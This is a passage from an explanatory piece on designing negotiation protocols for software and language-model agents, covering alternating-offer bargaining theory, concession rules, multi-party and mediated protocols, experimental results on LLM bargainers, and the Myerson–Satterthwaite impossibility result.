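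The expiry time lets the buyer's agent look elsewhere once the offer lapses. If the offer stood indefinitely, the agent could not bid on another camera without the risk of buying two. A Contract Net bidder with several bids outstanding faces a similar risk. FIPA defines its reply-by field as the time by which the sender would like an answer, so passing that time does not end the commitment. The field also follows the sender's own clock, but an expiry time needs a clock that both sides accept, such as that of the server that relays the messages.

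The signature covers all the other fields, so changing the price by even one cent makes it invalid. It shows that someone with the buyer's agent's secret key approved this exact message, but not that the buyer allowed his agent to spend $78. The buyer could sign a separate authorisation for up to $100, but his agent should show it only to the payment service, because it would reveal his reservation price to the seller. For the same reason, the offer leaves out both sides' limits.

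To accept, the seller's agent sends a similar message with "accept" as its type, 5 as its turn and "m-4" in the "answers" field. This message has no terms. FIPA allows an agent to attach new conditions to an acceptance. For example, one agent can offer a meeting at any time on Tuesday and the other can accept for 11:00. In a sale, that would let the seller's agent accept $78 and add a delivery charge. In the format described here, it has to make a new offer if it wants the charge.

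## Setting the rules for two parties

A message format defines what counts as an offer. The protocol also needs rules for who may send offers, how many they may send, and what happens when nobody accepts. These rules affect the price. In the standard model of bargaining, raising the limit from ten offers to eleven can lower the price of the camera by about $14, even though neither party's valuation changes.

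### Alternating offers

Under alternating offers, one agent proposes a price. The other either accepts, which ends the negotiation, or refuses and proposes its own price in the next round. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) works out what two rational bargainers would do if the rounds could go on forever. They settle because a delayed deal is worth less to them. The discount factor is the fraction of its value that a deal keeps when it is delayed by one round. With a discount factor of 0.9, a gain of $20 in the next round is worth $18 now.

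Suppose for the moment that both agents know both reservation prices and both discount factors. Let *x* be the share of the $40 surplus that the buyer keeps when his agent proposes, and *y* the share that the seller keeps when hers does. The buyer's agent should offer the seller just enough to make her indifferent between accepting and waiting. If she waits, her agent proposes next and she keeps *y*, which is worth only *d_seller* × *y* today. The same reasoning applies when her agent proposes, so there are two conditions:

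- 1 − *x* = *d_seller* × *y*
- 1 − *y* = *d_buyer* × *x*

Replacing *y* in the first condition with 1 − *d_buyer* × *x* from the second gives *x* = (1 − *d_seller*) / (1 − *d_buyer* × *d_seller*). In general, the side that proposes first keeps

(1 − *d_other*) / (1 − *d_own* × *d_other*).

If both discount factors are 0.9 and the buyer's agent makes the first offer, the buyer keeps 0.1/0.19, or 52.6%, of the surplus. That is $21.05, so he pays about $78.95. The seller's agent has no reason to refuse, because the seller gains $18.95 at that price. Her agent could propose $81.05 in the next round and gain her $21.05, but that later gain is also worth $18.95 now.

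If the seller's discount factor is 0.7, the buyer keeps 0.3/0.37, or 81.1%, of the surplus and pays about $67.57. If the seller's agent had made the first offer, the price would have been $70.81. Moving first is therefore worth about $3 to the seller, while her impatience costs her more than $11.

These strategies are the only equilibrium. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) gives a short proof by Avner Shaked and John Sutton. Let *m* be the smallest share the buyer could get in any equilibrium when his agent proposes. When the seller's agent proposes, the buyer's agent can refuse and get at least *m* a round later, so the seller can keep at most 1 − *d_buyer* × *m*. The buyer's agent therefore never has to give her more than *d_seller* times that amount, so *m* is at least 1 − *d_seller* × (1 − *d_buyer* × *m*). Solving for *m* shows that it is at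 least the share in the formula. The same argument with the bounds reversed shows that the largest share he could get is at most that figure, so the smallest and largest shares are equal.

The proof allows only threats that an agent would carry out if the other side ignored them. Announcing that $95 is the seller's final price has no effect in this model, because her agent would do better to keep bargaining after a refusal.

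The length of a round also affects the price. A party that loses 10% of a deal's value per day of delay loses almost nothing per second. Binmore and colleagues show that as rounds get shorter, the advantage of making the first offer disappears and only the parties' relative patience matters. If 0.9 and 0.7 are daily discount factors, the price approaches $69.12 whoever makes the first offer, compared with $80 if the parties are equally patient.

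Very fast rounds can also leave the price undetermined. When two people divide a dollar in whole cents and both discount factors exceed 0.99, any division can be an equilibrium, since nobody would wait a round to avoid losing so little. For a $40 surplus in whole cents, the threshold is 0.99975, and agents that exchange offers within seconds would usually have discount factors above that. Binmore and colleagues thought bargainers generally measure money more finely than the cost of delay, which would make this case rare. That may be true of people, but software can measure both as finely as needed.

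The cost of waiting can also be a fixed sum, such as a fee for each round. Rubinstein found that if the opening side pays the lower fee, it takes the whole surplus. If it pays the higher fee, it keeps only an amount equal to the other side's fee for one round. When the fees are equal, many outcomes are possible, including some with delay. In practice, a one-cent difference in fees seems unlikely to decide who gets a $40 surplus, but a platform has little reason to test this by charging the two sides different fees.

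### Why private limits cause delay

In the camera sale, neither agent knows the other's reservation price. Refusing an offer therefore delays the deal and also reveals something about the refusing agent's price.

In a simpler protocol, the buyer's agent makes up to two offers and the seller's agent can only accept or refuse. The discount factors are again 0.9 for the buyer and 0.7 for the seller. The buyer's agent estimates a 40% chance that the seller's limit is $60 and a 60% chance that it is $80. It could offer $80 and close the deal immediately, for a gain of $20.

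The buyer's agent does better by opening at $74. A seller whose limit is $60 would gain $14 by accepting. If she refuses, she can expect an offer of $80 in the second round, but that later $20 gain is also worth $14 now, so she may as well accept. A seller whose limit is $80 has to refuse. The buyer's agent then knows her limit and offers $80. Its expected gain from opening at $74 is 0.4 × $26 + 0.6 × 0.9 × $20, or $21.20.

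The buyer gains an extra $1.20 on average, and 60% of sales take one round longer than necessary. The buyer's agent could not have learned the seller's limit by asking, because a seller with a limit of $60 would also claim $80. A seller who waits is more convincing than one who only states a limit, because a seller with a low limit has more to lose by waiting.

When both sides can make offers, the theory often allows more than one outcome. Binmore and colleagues describe a later model of Rubinstein's in which one side does not know how patient the other is. In some equilibria, both the patient and the impatient type accept the same opening demand, while in others the patient type refuses it and gets better terms a round later. The outcome depends on what each agent would conclude from an unexpected offer, which a protocol cannot dictate. Language models seem to delay even more than private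 information can justify. Liang and Xu's agents took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with a theoretical benchmark of 1.25.

### Who opens and who makes the last offer

Most protocols limit the number of rounds so a negotiation cannot run forever. The economist Ingolf Ståhl showed how to solve such games by reasoning backwards from the end. Suppose that both agents again know everything, both discount factors are 0.9 and the buyer's agent opens. If the rules allow only one offer, the buyer's agent can propose $60, and the seller gains nothing by refusing. If they allow two, the seller's agent makes the second and can demand $100. That $40 gain is worth $36 to the seller in the first round, so the buyer's agent has to open at $96.

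| Offers allowed | Buyer's gain | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40.00 | $60.00 |
| 2 | $4.00 | $96.00 |
| 3 | $36.40 | $63.60 |
| 10 | $13.71 | $86.29 |
| 11 | $27.66 | $72.34 |
| No limit | $21.05 | $78.95 |

An odd limit on the number of offers gives the last offer to the buyer's agent, and an even limit gives it to the seller's. Raising the limit weakens the advantage of making the last offer, but faster bargaining strengthens it. With discount factors of 0.999 and a limit of ten offers, the seller's agent has the last offer and the price is $99.80. Quick rounds therefore remove the advantage of going first but make the last offer worth almost the entire surplus.

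Real bargainers are less extreme, partly because people refuse lopsided splits even when refusing costs them money. *Beating the Pool, Not the Game* (2026) describes a bargaining agent that uses Ståhl's method when it knows the limit and Rubinstein's formula otherwise, then makes the resulting split less lopsided. It offers at least 37% of the sum at stake to a human, 26% to another AI agent, and 32% to an opponent it cannot identify.

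A designer can also remove the known last round. Binmore and colleagues note that a fixed chance of breakdown after each refusal works much like a discount factor. If a program ended the negotiation with a probability of 10% after each refusal, even perfectly patient agents would have a reason to settle at $78.95, and neither could plan on making the final offer. However, agents that do not settle immediately would lose deals, because 41% of negotiations would have ended after five refusals. A probability of 1% reduces this loss to about 5% and puts the theoretical price at $79.90, very close to an equal split.

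A time limit favours the faster agent, which can send an offer just before the deadline and leave the other side time to accept but not to counter. Giving each agent a fixed time for each reply avoids this race. Tossing a coin to decide who opens treats the sides equally on average, although the result of any one sale may still depend on the toss. Two firms that trade every month could take turns opening.

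### Expiry, withdrawal and leaving

In Rubinstein's model, an offer lapses when the other side refuses it. A protocol could instead keep it open. Suppose the buyer's offer of $78 remains valid while the seller's agent counters with $85. The seller's agent can then try for a higher price and still accept $78 if that fails. The buyer's agent can anticipate this, so it has a reason to hold back its better offers. If a counter-offer cancels the offer it answers, the seller's agent risks a certain gain of $18 to try for $7 more.

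A very short expiry time works as an ultimatum only if the recipient believes that no further offer will follow. Whether or not the recipient believes this, a slow model or a principal who wants to approve the price personally may miss the deadline. The protocol can prevent this by requiring every offer to stay open for at least as long as a reply may take.

Agents that may withdraw offers can use those offers to probe the other side. The buyer's agent could bid $90, watch how the seller's agent responds, and withdraw the bid before it is accepted. One agent may also withdraw an offer just as the other accepts it, so the protocol has to specify which message counts, for example the one that reaches the server first. Banning withdrawal avoids both problems and works well with a short expiry time, which limits how long each offer binds its sender.

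The rules should also specify when an agent may leave. Suppose the seller has an offer of $70 from someone else. In the model with discount factors of 0.9, this offer doesn't change the price, because she already expects $78.95 and her threat to take $70 wouldn't be credible. An outside offer of $85 would force the buyer to pay $85. Binmore and colleagues derive this for a protocol in which an agent can leave only after refusing an offer, so the other side always has a last chance to keep it from leaving. If an agent may instead leave after the other side refuses its offer, it can present that offer as final. Shaked found some equilibria in which the other side believes this threat and others in which it does not. Letting agents leave only in reply to an offer avoids this uncertainty.

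### Concessions in one direction

Some protocols forbid an agent to take back a concession. In the monotonic concession protocol, which Jeffrey Rosenschein and Gilad Zlotkin set out in *Rules of Encounter* (1994), both agents make a proposal at the same time. They have a deal if either agent's proposal gives the other at least as much as that other agent asked for. Otherwise, in the next round, each agent may concede or repeat its last proposal. If neither concedes, the negotiation ends without a deal.

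The protocol does not specify who should concede or by how much. Rosenschein and Zlotkin recommend a strategy based on a rule by the economist Frederik Zeuthen, which compares how much each side can afford to risk a breakdown. An agent's risk is

(gain from its own proposal − gain from the other's proposal) / gain from its own proposal.

An agent with a risk near 1 would get almost nothing by giving in, so it has little to lose from a breakdown. The agent with the lower risk should concede just enough to make the other agent's risk the lower one.

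Suppose the seller's agent opens at $95 and the buyer's agent at $70, in whole dollars. The seller would gain $35 from her own proposal and $10 from the buyer's, so her risk is 25/35, or 0.71. The buyer would gain $30 from his own proposal and $5 from the seller's, so his risk is 25/30, or 0.83. The seller's agent concedes because her risk is lower. A price of $90 would make the risks equal, so the agent lowers its offer to $89.

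| Round | Seller asks | Buyer bids | Seller's risk | Buyer's risk | Who concedes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $95 | $70 | 0.71 | 0.83 | Seller |
| 2 | $89 | $70 | 0.66 | 0.63 | Buyer |
| 3 | $89 | $72 | 0.59 | 0.61 | Seller |
| 4 | $87 | $72 | 0.56 | 0.54 | Buyer |
| 11 | $81 | $80 | 0.048 | 0.050 | Seller |

From round 3 onwards the agents take turns conceding $2, until the seller's agent concedes the last dollar and they agree on $80 in round 12. At that price the product of the two gains, $20 × $20, is at its maximum. Economists call this outcome the Nash bargaining solution, and Binmore and colleagues explain that Zeuthen's rule leads to it in general.

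The rule works only if both agents know both limits. If the seller's agent convinced the buyer's agent that the seller's limit was $75, the procedure would end at about $87.50. When the two agents' risks are equal, each also does better if the other concedes, but if neither does, they lose the deal.

The protocol also limits how long bargaining can last. If offers are in whole dollars, a gap of $25 cannot last more than 25 rounds, because one agent must concede at least a dollar each round. If offers are in whole cents, it could last 2,500 rounds, so the rules need a minimum concession. The disadvantage is that an agent cannot take back a concession. If the buyer's agent bids $87 when it meant $78, or learns halfway through that the battery is dead, it cannot lower its bid.

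A stricter rule would bind the side that refuses an offer. *Repeated bargaining* cites a 1993 model by Chaim Fershtman and Daniel Seidmann in which a side that has refused a share will not accept less later. Under this rule, a seller's agent that refused $78 could never sell for $77, so it could raise its own minimum by refusing offers.

### Conceding by the clock

Agents that do not know the other side's limit need a simpler strategy. Peyman Faratin, Carles Sierra and Nicholas Jennings (1998), in *Negotiation Decision Functions for Autonomous Agents*, proposed several, including formulas that depend on the remaining time, on available resources or on the other side's behaviour. The time-dependent version is the easiest to program. A buyer's agent offers

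opening bid + (limit − opening bid) × (*t*/*T*)^(1/β),

where *t* is the time so far, *T* is the deadline, and β sets the pace. At β = 1 the agent concedes steadily. Below 1 it holds out and concedes late, and above 1 it gives way early. A seller's agent follows the same curve downwards. Each agent accepts an offer if it is at least as good as what the agent was about to propose.

Suppose the seller's agent opens at $95 with β = 1, and the buyer's agent starts from $65 with β = 0.5. They alternate offers, with a deadline of *T* = 10. The seller's agent asks $95 at time 0, the buyer's agent bids $65.35 at time 1, and the next offers are $88, $68.15, $81, $73.75 and $74. At time 7 the buyer's agent would bid $82.15, which is more than the seller's $74, so it accepts. With β = 1, it would have accepted $81 at time 5. The lower β saves the buyer $7 but takes two more messages.

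If both agents use β = 0.5, they settle at $82.15 with the message at time 8. At β = 0.1, they barely change their offers until the last moment and settle at time 10, so a single lost message could prevent a deal. The formula also does not depend on the counterpart's offers, which makes it predictable enough for a counterpart to exploit.

### How language models bargain under such rules

*LLMs at the Bargaining Table* (Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2024) compared a language model's prices with those given by Rubinstein's formula. Two copies of Gemini 1.0 Ultra, now long outdated, took turns sending messages, and the seller went first. Each message had to take one of five forms: an offer, a counter-offer, an acceptance, a rejection or an end to the conversation. In one set of tests, both agents knew the seller's cost, fixed at $1,000, and the buyer's value, which ranged from $1,000 to $2,900.

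According to the formula, the seller's share should depend on patience and not on the size of the surplus. The share became roughly stable once the buyer's value reached $2,000. Agents told to be patient gave the seller about 63% of the surplus, and agents told they were busy and wanted to close quickly gave her about 78%. As the theory predicts, opening gave the seller an advantage, and that advantage grew with impatience.

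The match is weaker evidence than it may appear, because Deng and colleagues never gave the agents a discount factor. They inferred factors from the prices, about 0.59 for the patient agents and 0.28 for the impatient ones. Any steady seller's share between 50% and 100% would have produced some discount factor, so only the steadiness of the share and the direction of its change test the model. When only the buyer's agent knew both figures, the impatient seller's opening advantage disappeared.

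In a separate set of tests, neither agent knew the other's limit, but patient agents still traded in about 92% of the cases where a deal was possible. Some deals failed because an agent bargained too hard. In one case, a seller's agent with a limit of $1,000 turned down $1,050 and asked for $1,200, and the buyer's agent, whose limit was $1,100, ended the conversation.

Newer models respond strongly to the message limit and to what they know. In *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026), ten models bargained against copies of themselves over a single item, with limits of two, four or six messages. Each new proposal replaced the previous one, and the last message could only accept or reject. Because every message limit was even, the side that opened always had the last chance to propose. The prompts mentioned no cost of delay, so if both sides' price limits were known,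 backward reasoning would give the opener nearly the whole surplus whatever the message limit.

GPT-5.1 came close to this with two messages. When its agents knew both limits, sellers took 97.3% of the surplus if they opened and 0.4% if they responded. In the camera sale, those shares would mean prices of $98.92 and $60.16. With six messages, the shares were 74.5% and 32.6%. Most of the other models for which Erdogan and colleagues report details also divided the surplus more evenly when they had more messages, contrary to the theory. Grok 4.7 was an exception, as its sellers still took 98.7% when they opened a six-message negotiation. A designer who wants balanced prices should therefore avoid single-offer rules, but cannot rely on a higher message limit to balance prices with every model.

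In one condition, the protocol revealed less, with a verifier confirming only that some price would benefit both sides. With four messages, GPT-5.1 reached agreement 70% of the time in this condition and 93.3% of the time under full disclosure. But full disclosure also made its deals far more lopsided. Their average balance fell from 0.84 to 0.24, on a scale where an equal split scores 1 and a 90–10 split scores 0.36. When Erdogan and colleagues counted failed negotiations as zero, full disclosure still improved the six-message score for seven of the ten models. It helped every tested pairing of different models when the surplus was small, but harmed every pairing that included GPT-5.1 when the surplus was large.

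Information was most useful to the agent making the offer. When the seller opened a two-message negotiation, telling only the seller's agent both limits raised its gain for all ten models, compared with the bare confirmation. When the buyer opened, the same information did not improve the seller's result for nine of the ten models.

GPT-5.1 also raised its demands near the end. With six messages and full disclosure, 17 of its 30 negotiations reached a final offer on the fifth message, and in 13 of those the agent demanded more than in its previous proposal. A ban on taking back concessions would have blocked all 13. The deadline may not be the cause, since disclosure also affected which negotiations lasted that long. All these agents could also send text with their prices, so the figures may differ in a channel that carries only numbers.

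In 13 of 270 negotiations, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept a price that would have lost it money, and the researchers' software blocked the deal. In 11 of these cases, the model argued for rejection in its written reasoning. The required JSON format put the decision before the reasoning, so the model may have decided before doing the arithmetic. Putting the reasoning first might help. The shared protocol cannot catch this error without access to the agent's limit, so each principal's own software should check the price against that limit before sending an acceptance.

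## Setting the rules for several parties and many issues

Between two agents, a single acceptance closes the deal, and the agent that refuses an offer makes the next one. These rules are incomplete when there are three parties. Suppose the camera has to be shipped, and the seller, the buyer and a courier must all agree on what the buyer pays and how the other two divide it. The seller still wants at least $60, and the buyer will pay at most $100 in total. Delivery costs the courier $8, which leaves a surplus of $32. If the courier's agent accepts an offer that the seller's agent refuses, the protocol needs rules for whether the acceptance still counts and who proposes next.

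A ban on taking back concessions also becomes ambiguous with several parties. If the buyer's agent raises the seller's payment by $5 and cuts the courier's by $5, it has conceded to one party at the other's expense. *Alternating Offers Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation* (Aydoğan, Festen and colleagues, 2017) discusses Ulle Endriss's extension of the monotonic concession protocol to several parties. Most of his definitions of a concession require an agent to know the others' preferences. The exception requires only that the new offer be worse than the last one for the agent making it. The buyer's $5 shift would not qualify, because the buyer still pays the same total.

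Rubinstein's single equilibrium price for two parties also does not hold for three. Avner Shaked showed that when three equally patient parties must all agree and the discount factor is at least 0.5, any division of the surplus can be an equilibrium. If a proposer departs from the expected division, its offer must leave at least one of the other two with no more than half the surplus. That party will refuse if everyone expects it to get the whole surplus in the next round. With two parties this threat of refusal fails, because the proposer can always offer the other side slightly more than it could gain by waiting.

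These problems arise only when one deal needs everyone's consent. A buyer who haggles with five couriers and hires one is conducting five two-party negotiations.

### Offers that pass around the table

Aydoğan and colleagues describe two protocols for joint agreements. In the stacked alternating offers protocol, the agents act in a fixed order, and everyone sees every move. On its turn, an agent can accept the latest offer, replace it with a new one, or walk away, which ends the negotiation for all. The camera sale might go like this:

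| Turn | Agent | Move | Seller gets | Courier gets | Buyer pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seller's | Offer | $82 | $12 | $94 |
| 2 | Buyer's | Offer | $70 | $12 | $82 |
| 3 | Courier's | Accept | | | |
| 4 | Seller's | Offer | $75 | $12 | $87 |
| 5 | Buyer's | Accept | | | |
| 6 | Courier's | Accept | | | |

An agent that makes an offer counts as having accepted it, so a deal among *n* agents needs *n* − 1 consecutive acceptances, or two when there are three agents. Each agent whose acceptance is needed can hold out for more. At turn 4, the seller's agent could have closed the deal at $70, but it made a new offer, which cancelled the courier's acceptance. The courier's agent had the same power at turn 6 and could have asked for $17.

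*MOPaC* (2022) describes one remedy, a protocol in which some of the parties can make a deal without the rest. This would help here if a second courier were taking part, but not if the only courier refused.

The alternating multiple offers protocol still requires unanimity but lets the agents compare offers. Each round begins with one offer from every agent, and no offer cancels another. Every agent then votes on every offer, including its own, starting with the seller's, then the buyer's, then the courier's. The first offer that everyone accepts becomes the deal, so the voting order can decide between two offers that would both have passed. No agent can walk away, but any agent can keep voting no until the deadline.

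Separate votes show each agent who objected to what, but they require many more messages. A full round takes *n* messages in the stacked protocol and *n* + *n*² with separate votes. For three agents, that is 3 messages versus 12, and for ten agents, 10 versus 110. A designer could reduce *n* + *n*² to 2*n* by having each agent send all its votes in one message.

Aydoğan and colleagues compared the two protocols in ten scenarios, each with between 216 and 2,304 possible deals. In each negotiation, three agents of the same type had three minutes to agree. Across 600 negotiations per protocol, the stacked protocol produced a higher average total value in every scenario. In the scenario with the largest gap, it averaged 2.36 and the other protocol averaged 2.01, on a scale where 3 would mean that every agent got its ideal deal.

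Speed probably explains much of the difference, since the agents completed about 15,000 rounds with the stacked protocol and 3,000 with the other. They also conceded based on elapsed time and ignored the votes when choosing offers, so the experiment does not show how much an agent could gain from using the votes. Speed also matters for language models. If agents need five seconds per message, they can send 36 messages in total in three minutes, enough for twelve stacked rounds or three rounds with separate votes.

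Neither experiments nor theory have established whether the agent that goes first has an advantage. Aydoğan and colleagues ran the three agents in every possible order but left this question for later work, so a random order is sensible here too.

### One draft that everyone votes on

Exchanging offers also becomes harder as the number of terms grows. Fifty yes-or-no clauses allow about 10^15 contracts, too many for an agent to examine one by one. The clauses may interact. For example, a buyer may want a couch only if the matching chair comes with it.

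Diplomats negotiate complicated agreements by working from a single text. A mediator writes a draft, the parties criticise it, and the mediator revises it until they can all accept it. No party has to make an opening demand or retreat from one. Simmons's *A History of Roger Fisher's Single Negotiating Text* traces the method to Roger Fisher, co-author of the negotiation handbook *Getting to Yes*. President Jimmy Carter used it to mediate between Egypt and Israel at Camp David in September 1978. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the summit mentions multiple annotated drafts of the two framework documents.

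Klein, Faratin and colleagues (2003), in *Protocols for Negotiating Complex Contracts*, turned the method into an algorithm, citing a 1982 book by the negotiation scholar Howard Raiffa. Their contract is a string of 100 clauses, each either in or out. The mediator starts with a random string and then repeats these steps:

1. Change one randomly chosen clause.
2. Ask each agent to accept or reject the new draft.
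3. Keep the change if both accept. Otherwise go back to the last draft that both accepted.

After a fixed number of drafts, the current one becomes the contract. A clause can also have more than two values. *Nonlinear Negotiation Approaches for Complex-Network Optimization* (2019) applies the same protocol to Wi-Fi, where each clause sets the channel for one access point.

A negotiation can get stuck if the parties vote in the obvious way, accepting only improvements. Suppose the camera's owner could add her spare lens for $10 and an adapter for $4. As before, the lens is worth $5 to her and $25 to the buyer, but now he can use it only with the adapter. The adapter is worth $1 to her and nothing to him by itself.

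| Draft | Seller's extra gain | Buyer's extra gain |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0 | $0 |
| Adapter only | $3 | −$4 |
| Lens only | $5 | −$10 |
| Both | $8 | $11 |

When the current draft includes neither the adapter nor the lens, the mediator can propose adding one but not both. The buyer's agent rejects either addition, so the agents never vote on the draft with both, which each agent would prefer to neither.

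A more flexible agent sometimes accepts a worse draft, with probability e^(−loss/*T*). The temperature *T* starts high and falls during the negotiation. At *T* = 10, the buyer's agent accepts the adapter alone about 67% of the time, and both agents then accept the lens. At *T* = 1, it accepts the adapter alone less than 2% of the time. Engineers call this simulated annealing and use it in many kinds of search.

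Klein and colleagues gave every pair of clauses a random value for each agent, so most clauses interacted. The table shows the results for each pairing of agents. An agent's own result is a percentage of what it would get from its ideal contract, so the two agents usually cannot both reach 100%.

| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Joint value, % of best | Agent 1's result | Agent 2's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
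| Improvements only | Improvements only | 86% | 73% | 74% |
| Improvements only | Flexible | 86% | 99% | 51% |
| Flexible | Flexible | 98% | 84% | 84% |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each agent does better by accepting only drafts that improve its own position, whatever the other does, but two agents that do this end up worse off than two flexible ones. A flexible agent loses to an inflexible one because its concessions are hard to undo. For example, if the buyer's agent accepts a clause that helps only the seller, an inflexible seller's agent will reject any later draft that merely removes it.

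A single text is therefore not enough by itself. In a separate experiment by Klein and colleagues, agents exchanged ordinary offers over interacting clauses and reached 94% of the best joint value. Those contracts had only 40 clauses, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that inflexible voters with a mediator can do worse than ordinary bargainers without one.

### Making flexibility safe

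An agent might start out flexible and become inflexible if its counterpart turns out to be inflexible too. Klein, Faratin and colleagues (2003) found in *Negotiating Complex Contracts* that the switch came too late, because the difference in voting became clear only after several hundred drafts and the first 100 had already fixed 40% to 60% of the final joint value. Starting at a low temperature protected the flexible agent, but the joint value was then barely higher than with two inflexible agents.

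They made the mediator flexible instead. The agents can vote only for improvements, but the mediator sometimes builds on a draft they rejected. A strong accept counts 1, a weak accept 0, a weak reject −1 and a strong reject −2, and the mediator keeps any draft with a total of zero or more. A strong accept can therefore override a weak reject, as might happen with the camera's adapter. With honest votes, this method reached about 99% of the best joint value.

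But an agent can exaggerate by calling all its votes strong. Against an honest agent, the exaggerator got 93% of its ideal and the honest one 66%. Klein and colleagues then added a limit: an agent that had won three more overrides than its counterpart had to wait for the counterpart to catch up. With this limit, the exaggerator got 78% and the honest agent 81%, because the exaggerator had used up its overrides on small gains. Two honest agents each got 84%.

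This result is experimental and does not prove incentive compatibility. Klein and colleagues tested agents that exaggerated all the time, at random or near the end, but a capable agent might find a more effective strategy. The override rule also does not guarantee that a deal is individually rational, since several small losses could add up to a contract that is worse for a party than no deal. A practical version would need a final vote in which any party could reject the finished contract.

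Klein and colleagues also designed a version without the mediator. The agents take turns proposing a change to one clause, and a fair random draw that both can observe decides whether a rejected change goes through. Each agent starts with two tokens and must give one to its counterpart for each override. This version also reached 99%, with about 200 exchanges instead of the 2,500 drafts in the mediated experiments.

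All these experiments had two agents. More agents can vote under the same rules, but they will all agree less often. If each agent had an independent 50% chance of accepting a change, two agents would both accept one change in four, and ten would all accept about one in 1,000.

### Bids on whole combinations

Takayuki Ito, Hiromitsu Hattori and Mark Klein took another approach to interacting terms. Each agent privately samples random contracts from its own list of possibilities and improves each one by small changes. It then sends the mediator bids on the best ones it has found. Each bid has a stated value and can cover many contracts, for example any that include the lens and adapter with delivery from Monday to Thursday. The mediator looks for sets of bids, one from each agent, that a single contract can satisfy, and chooses the set with the highest total value.

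In the camera sale, the buyer's agent would bid $11 for the lens and adapter together, and the seller's agent would bid $8. The mediator would find the match without first proposing a draft that the buyer dislikes.

The search grows quickly with the number of parties. If each agent sends 100 bids, the mediator has a million combinations to check for three agents and ten billion for five. It may also find no match, because each agent bids only on what it likes. *Balancing Utility and Deal Probability for Auction-based Negotiations* reports that this kind of method performs far worse when terms interact very strongly, and proposes that agents weigh a bid's value against its chance of producing a deal. Fujita, Ito and Klein (2011) also tried to reduce the high failure rate, by having the mediator group terms that depend on one another.

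### What the mediator learns

In the single-text protocol, the mediator doesn't need to know what a contract is worth to any agent. But the mediator changes one clause at a time, so each vote reveals whether an agent favors that change given the rest of the draft. After 2,500 votes, the mediator may know enough to predict which contracts the agent would accept. If the counterparts can see the votes, they learn the same things, which is a reason to keep votes secret and use as few drafts as possible.

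Agents reveal more when they bid, because their bids include values and show which combinations they prefer. Hattori, Klein and Ito (2007) tried to limit how much agents reveal by having them and the mediator narrow down the possible contracts in several phases. They report that the method is practical for up to ten agents.

A dishonest mediator could sell this information to one of the parties. It could also propose mostly changes that help one side, stop when the draft favours that side, or ignore votes and blame the random draw. Klein and colleagues recognised this last danger and reduced it by limiting overrides. A public record of the drafts and random draws would make the other abuses easier to detect. In a dispute between competing firms, the mediator should not belong to either firm.

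Sometimes no suitable mediator is available. *Evolutionary-aided negotiation model for bilateral bargaining in Ambient Intelligence domains* (2016) gives the example of a shopping mall, where many competing shops bargain with customers who come and go. The paper uses a two-party protocol in which an agent can send several alternative offers in one turn and the recipient can accept any of them. This lets the agents explore several combinations of terms without revealing them to an outsider.

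For three to five parties with a handful of terms, the stacked protocol is probably the best starting point, since it needs no mediator and few messages. Separate votes are worth the extra messages when the agents can learn from objections. A single text helps when there are dozens of interacting terms, because an agent only has to compare two drafts at a time. Asking a language model to judge thousands of drafts would be slow and expensive, so the agent's principal would need a scoring program to vote instead. Bidding suits a small group whose agents can value whole combinations of terms and trust the mediator with those values.

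### Language models in a three-player market

In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested how language models trade in a group when they can send only structured offers. Three players each started with ten chips of every colour in the game. A green chip was worth $0.50 to everyone, while each player had a private value between $0.10 and $1.00 for every other colour. On its turn, a player offered some chips of one colour in exchange for some of another. The other two accepted or declined at the same time, and if both accepted, a random draw decided which of them got the trade.

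For example, a player who valued red chips at $0.90 could offer five green chips for four red ones and gain $1.10. A player who valued red at $0.30 would gain $1.30 by accepting.

The researchers recruited 216 people, who played in groups of three, and then repeated the same games with groups of AI agents. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both released in 2024, played with simple instructions. The researchers also wrote a conventional program for this game. It kept a list of the values that the other players might have, removed those that did not fit their decisions, and chose the offer with the highest expected gain. Efficiency was as follows:

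| Chip colours | People | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Conventional program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 69% | 42% | 74% |
| 3 | 59% | 62% | 42% | 80% |
| 4 | 54% | 54% | 37% | 73% |

GPT-4o and the human players did not differ significantly in any version. The program's lead over both was significant only with three or four colours, where more trades were possible.

The totals were similar, but the behaviour differed. People tended to offer about as many chips as they asked for, and many said afterwards that they had tried to be fair. The language models often offered more chips than they requested, sometimes five for one, and many of their proposals lost them money. Other players rarely refused these offers. The program asked for more than it gave and was often refused, but still created the most value. Prompting the language models to compare several offers before choosing one did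 not significantly change the total.

Newer models may trade better, but the program's advantage is a reason to have a conventional program choose the offers after a language model has helped the principal work out what each term is worth. Qian and colleagues suggest a similar combination, though they warn that the program's hard bargaining might damage trust between parties who meet again.

The experiment did not mix types of player, so it does not show how a generous language model would fare against the program. Each trade also needed only two players' consent, so nobody could block a deal between the others. There is less evidence on language models that must reach unanimous agreement through structured offers, and the three-party trial by Albayaydh and Zhao failed.

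## Replacing bargaining with posted prices, sealed bids or an arbiter

Haggling over a price takes time, rewards the agent with the better strategy and sometimes fails even when a deal would benefit both sides. A designer can replace it with a posted price, sealed bids or an arbiter program that calculates a price from both sides' limits. All three avoid persuasion and delay, but none solves the problem that each side knows only its own limit.

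### What no protocol can achieve

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, asked whether any rules could make a buyer and a seller trade exactly when the buyer values the item more. They proved that no rules can, under these conditions:

- One seller and one buyer trade one indivisible item, and each cares only about its average gain in money.
- Each side knows its own reservation price. About the other's, it knows only the range and how likely each value is. The two prices are statistically independent.
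- Every value within each range is possible, and the two ranges overlap.
- Either side may stay out, so each must expect at least to break even, given its own limit.
- Nobody else puts money in.

The theorem covers haggling as well as sealed bids, because of an argument called the revelation principle. Suppose two agents haggle under some protocol, and each uses the strategy that works best against the other's. Their principals could instead give both strategies to a program, tell it their limits and let it play out the negotiation. Neither principal would gain by lying, because the program would then bargain as if the limit were different, and the agent's strategy was already the best one for the true limit. Every protocol therefore has an equivalent that is incentive-compatible, meaning that reporting one's true limit is a best choice. A proof that no incentive-compatible mechanism is fully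 efficient therefore applies to every protocol.

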